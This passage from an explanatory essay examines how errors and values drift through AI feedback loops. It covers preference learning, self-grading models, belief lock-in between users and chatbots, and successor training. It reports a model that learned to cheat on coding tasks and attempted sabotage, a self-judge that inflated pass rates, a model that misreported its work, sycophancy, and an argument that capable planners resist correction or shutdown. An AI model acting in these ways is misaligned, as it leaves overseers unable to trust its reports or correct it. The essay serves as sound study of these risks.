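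This supports retraining on fresh feedback and partly addresses the concern Casper and colleagues raised about mistakes building up between the reward model and the policy. The experiment shows that repetition can remove mistakes in learning what raters prefer. But because the simulated raters were right by definition, it could not have shown anything about mistakes in the preferences themselves.

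### Fast convergence, and what it converges to

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why fresh comparisons help so much. Suppose the starting model gives a really good answer once in a thousand attempts. Most comparisons of its answers are then between two mediocre ones. After one round the model might give good answers one time in ten, so the next comparisons are far more informative. The paper proves that with enough comparisons per round, the model's distance to the best policy shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time, down to a small remainder set by the amount of data.

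Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the good answers, R how far away the best policy may be, and ε the distance the developers will accept. Ignoring constants, using only old comparisons from the starting model would require C/ε² comparisons. Using fresh comparisons would require about the larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε). If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the total falls from a million with old comparisons to about 39,000 with fresh ones.

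This corresponds to a ρ well below 1 in the simple model. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and judge by the right standard. Kim and colleagues say that if the raters don't, the model will converge to the raters' preferences instead. Systematic error doesn't slow this convergence. In the earlier example, raters preferred agreement with the myth about muscle and fat in 55% of comparisons. Fresh feedback from the same raters would bring a model quickly and reliably to the policy their choices imply, which at β = 10 agrees with the myth 76% of the time.

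Shi and colleagues' proof that some loss from systematic error is unavoidable supports the same conclusion. If raters are biased by the same amount each time, their total error grows with every comparison, so the average loss levels off above zero. A constant bias adds an error that more rounds of feedback from the same raters cannot remove, though it does not cause runaway growth by itself.

A constant lean does grow under one common design, which measures RLHF's KL penalty from the previous round's model instead of the original one. Kim and colleagues point out that the reward is then applied again in every round, so K rounds at pressure β equal one round at pressure Kβ. With β at 5, the model in the muscle example would agree with the myth 54% of the time after one round, 76% after two, 90% after three and 96% after four, even though the raters' lean stayed at 55 to 45. Developers can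 avoid this by keeping the original model as the reference, or by subtracting the reward already trained into the model.

### Models that grade themselves

Errors can also grow if the judge changes along with the model or shares its weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on its verdicts. Zhou made the problems harder by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning, and checked the answers against a hidden key that played no part in training.

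Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. In a smaller test over five rounds, the pass rate stayed around 90% and accuracy was still flat. The model got better at producing wrong answers that looked right, though no worse at mathematics, so the judge's error grew. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

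Adding judges from other companies' model families did not solve the problem. A panel that accepted an answer only if three different models all approved still passed 55% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. Training with this kind of judge prevented the problem.

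This kind of growth is limited, because a judge can only wrongly approve answers that are wrong. When the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap between the verdicts and the truth was about 9 points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. Today's strongest models rarely fail at school mathematics, so for them the risk is in tasks they often get wrong. The remedy also works only for questions with a definite answer. A judge could first write its own reply to the man at the bar, but comparing it with the model's might not show whether the model's was good, because two good replies might differ and two bad ones might share the same warmth.

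Other loops of this kind have made biases stronger. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that political bias increased over repeated rounds of self-training, and that models came to prefer their own outputs more strongly when they supplied their own rewards. The political bias grew even when researchers controlled for model collapse, in which models trained on other models' text gradually lose the variety of the original data. Keeping the data varied therefore doesn't guarantee that a bias will fade.

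### Users who learn from a model that learns from them

In all these cases the people stayed the same. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study users who learn from a model that also learns from them. A user tells the AI what they believe, the AI combines this with what others believe, and the user takes its answer as independent evidence. But the answer already includes the user's own opinion, so the user counts that opinion twice. The AI then learns from the user's increased confidence.

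In their mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate a quantity. Each person also gets fresh evidence of their own at every step. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. One trip round the loop multiplies the recycled evidence by

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

This number corresponds to ρ. If it is 1 or less, the fresh evidence outweighs the recycled evidence and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows faster than the fresh evidence accumulates, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, the number is 0.25 if both weights are 0.05, and 4 if both are 0.2.

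Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since 100 people need weights only a little above 0.1. This assumes that the AI adds up everyone's evidence without giving each person less weight as the group grows. If it gave each person a weight of 0.01, so that the crowd counted as one person, the number would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The researchers acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows. The model also leaves out people who check facts or realise where the AI got its opinion.

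They tested the idea in two ways. In a simulation, 100 AI agents with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarised what they all thought. Opinions converged, and in one case two opposed camps had merged into one after 200 rounds. The simulation shows how the loop could work, but simulated people told to trust an authority may be easier to persuade than real ones. They also studied messages that real users sent to ChatGPT's underlying models, and found that the variety of concepts dropped suddenly and lastingly after some new versions came out. In other cases, variety rose over time. A new version can also change who uses a product and for what, so the drops suggest a loop but are weaker evidence that anyone's values changed.

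Feedback between people and machines can also correct errors. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) compares loops in a recommender system. If each recommendation makes interested users more interested and uninterested users even less interested, small differences grow. If each recommendation only gives the system new, accurate information about what users like, its early measurement errors disappear. The outcome depends on whether the loop changes the system's estimate or the thing it is estimating.

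This complicates the advice to retrain often. Fresh feedback corrects an outdated estimate. But *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) finds that an AI that updates quickly on a population's current beliefs also picks up distortions it helped create, and feeds them back. Old data would be free of the AI's influence but out of date. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that filtering out machine-written text cannot remove this influence from newer data, because AI may already have influenced the people who write the remaining text.

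*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a sycophantic assistant may hide the disagreements that would otherwise have prompted its users to correct it. It also describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant closely aligned with a user locks them into the preferences it learned in the past. A partial remedy is to track where opinions came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to give less weight to reports that repeat earlier ones. In a simulated loop of three rounds, this reduced drift by 65–77% for one family of models and 79–91% for another. Tracking may be harder with real users, who seldom say which of their opinions began with a chatbot and often may not know.

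### Drift during later training

An AI's values, or whatever in it plays that part, can also change when developers train it for something else. The clearest recent evidence is a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which learning to cheat on coding tasks led a model to attempt sabotage that nobody had rewarded. Williams and colleagues had earlier seen a narrower change, in which harmful replies became more extreme over repeated training on users' ratings.

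Good conduct can also last through later training. It did when Kutasov and colleagues taught models about Anthropic's constitution and then used reinforcement learning to train them for harmlessness. This was an easy test because the later training also rewarded good conduct. Training that rewards cheating would be a harder test, and the researchers do not expect their methods to be enough on their own.

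Comparisons between released models give no clear estimate of ρ. Anthropic's models improved on audits during 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations in 2026. But the developers had also changed the data, the methods and the size of the training runs between models, and people had repaired faults. Audits also measure behaviour, so they could miss a change in values that had not yet affected it.

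### Models that help to train their successors

Paul Christiano has argued that later models can improve even if the current one is not perfectly aligned. A corrigible AI accepts correction and helps people to correct it. An AI that is roughly corrigible would tell its overseers about its faults and about mistakes in its training, because they would want to know, and it would try to make its successor easier to correct. If its idea of helpfulness were slightly wrong, it would help people correct that too. Christiano compares this to a basin, in which anything that starts near enough to the bottom rolls towards it.

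In the simple model, this means ρ depends on the size of the error. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that ρ is a tenth of the current error in points, since a worse model corrects errors less well, and that each generation adds 1 point of new error. A model that starts with an error of 8 points has successors at 7.4, 6.5, 5.2 and 3.7, and the error eventually settles near 1.1. A model that starts at 10 has successors at 11, 13.1, 18.2 and 34. The two models start with similar errors but on opposite sides of the edge of the basin, which is at about 8.9 points in this example.

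Chen and colleagues' automated researchers give Christiano's argument some practical support, but people chose the faults for them to repair and supplied the measurements. The argument requires a model to point out, unprompted, faults that nobody has thought to measure.

The most direct objection is that a model's willingness to be corrected may itself be flawed. A model that misreports its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, will probably misreport its safety work too. An honest model can also miss its successor's errors. Zhou's panel of judges passed more than half of the wrong answers without trying to deceive anyone.

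Yudkowsky objects more fundamentally that deference conflicts with how a capable planner works, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once someone has switched the planner off or changed its goal. He thinks there is no broad basin, and that a system that starts slightly wrong will tend to argue or plan its way out of being corrected. Christiano would reply that an AI can want to help its overseers without first having a separate goal to protect. Like Byrnes and Carlsmith on constraints, they disagree about what training produces. Today's models don't settle the disagreement because people can still overrule them.

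Values might also disappear even if the AI does not resist correction. *Value drift threat models*, an essay on an alignment forum, describes an imagined AI with many separate motives, including care for people. When the AI designs a successor, interests in building tools or gaining power are likely to survive, because they are useful almost anywhere. Care for people survives only if each designer understands it and remembers to include it. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing it on, the chance of it lasting ten generations would be about 35%.

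The essay suggests several ways a value could be lost from one round to the next. An AI's motives when writing a careful specification may differ from those that guide its daily work, much as people who love having fun leave it out when they write moral philosophy. A few strong motives may determine most of the design. The AI might notice the change and approve of it, as people now approve of the moral changes that ended slavery. One reader objected that some important choices are easy to get right, such as declining an offer to destroy the world. The author replied that the choice gets harder when it involves defining what counts as a human.

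The essay is speculative, and its author would not be surprised if these particular failures never happened. They also require each AI to build the next with nobody outside the process to correct it. Developers in 2026 still write down the values they want, choose the training data and test the result, so they can restore a lost value if they notice it is missing. That protection weakens as models take over more of this work. Researchers could measure the effect on a small scale by planting a known fault in a model, letting it help train a successor without human repairs, and checking whether the fault grows or shrinks over several generations.
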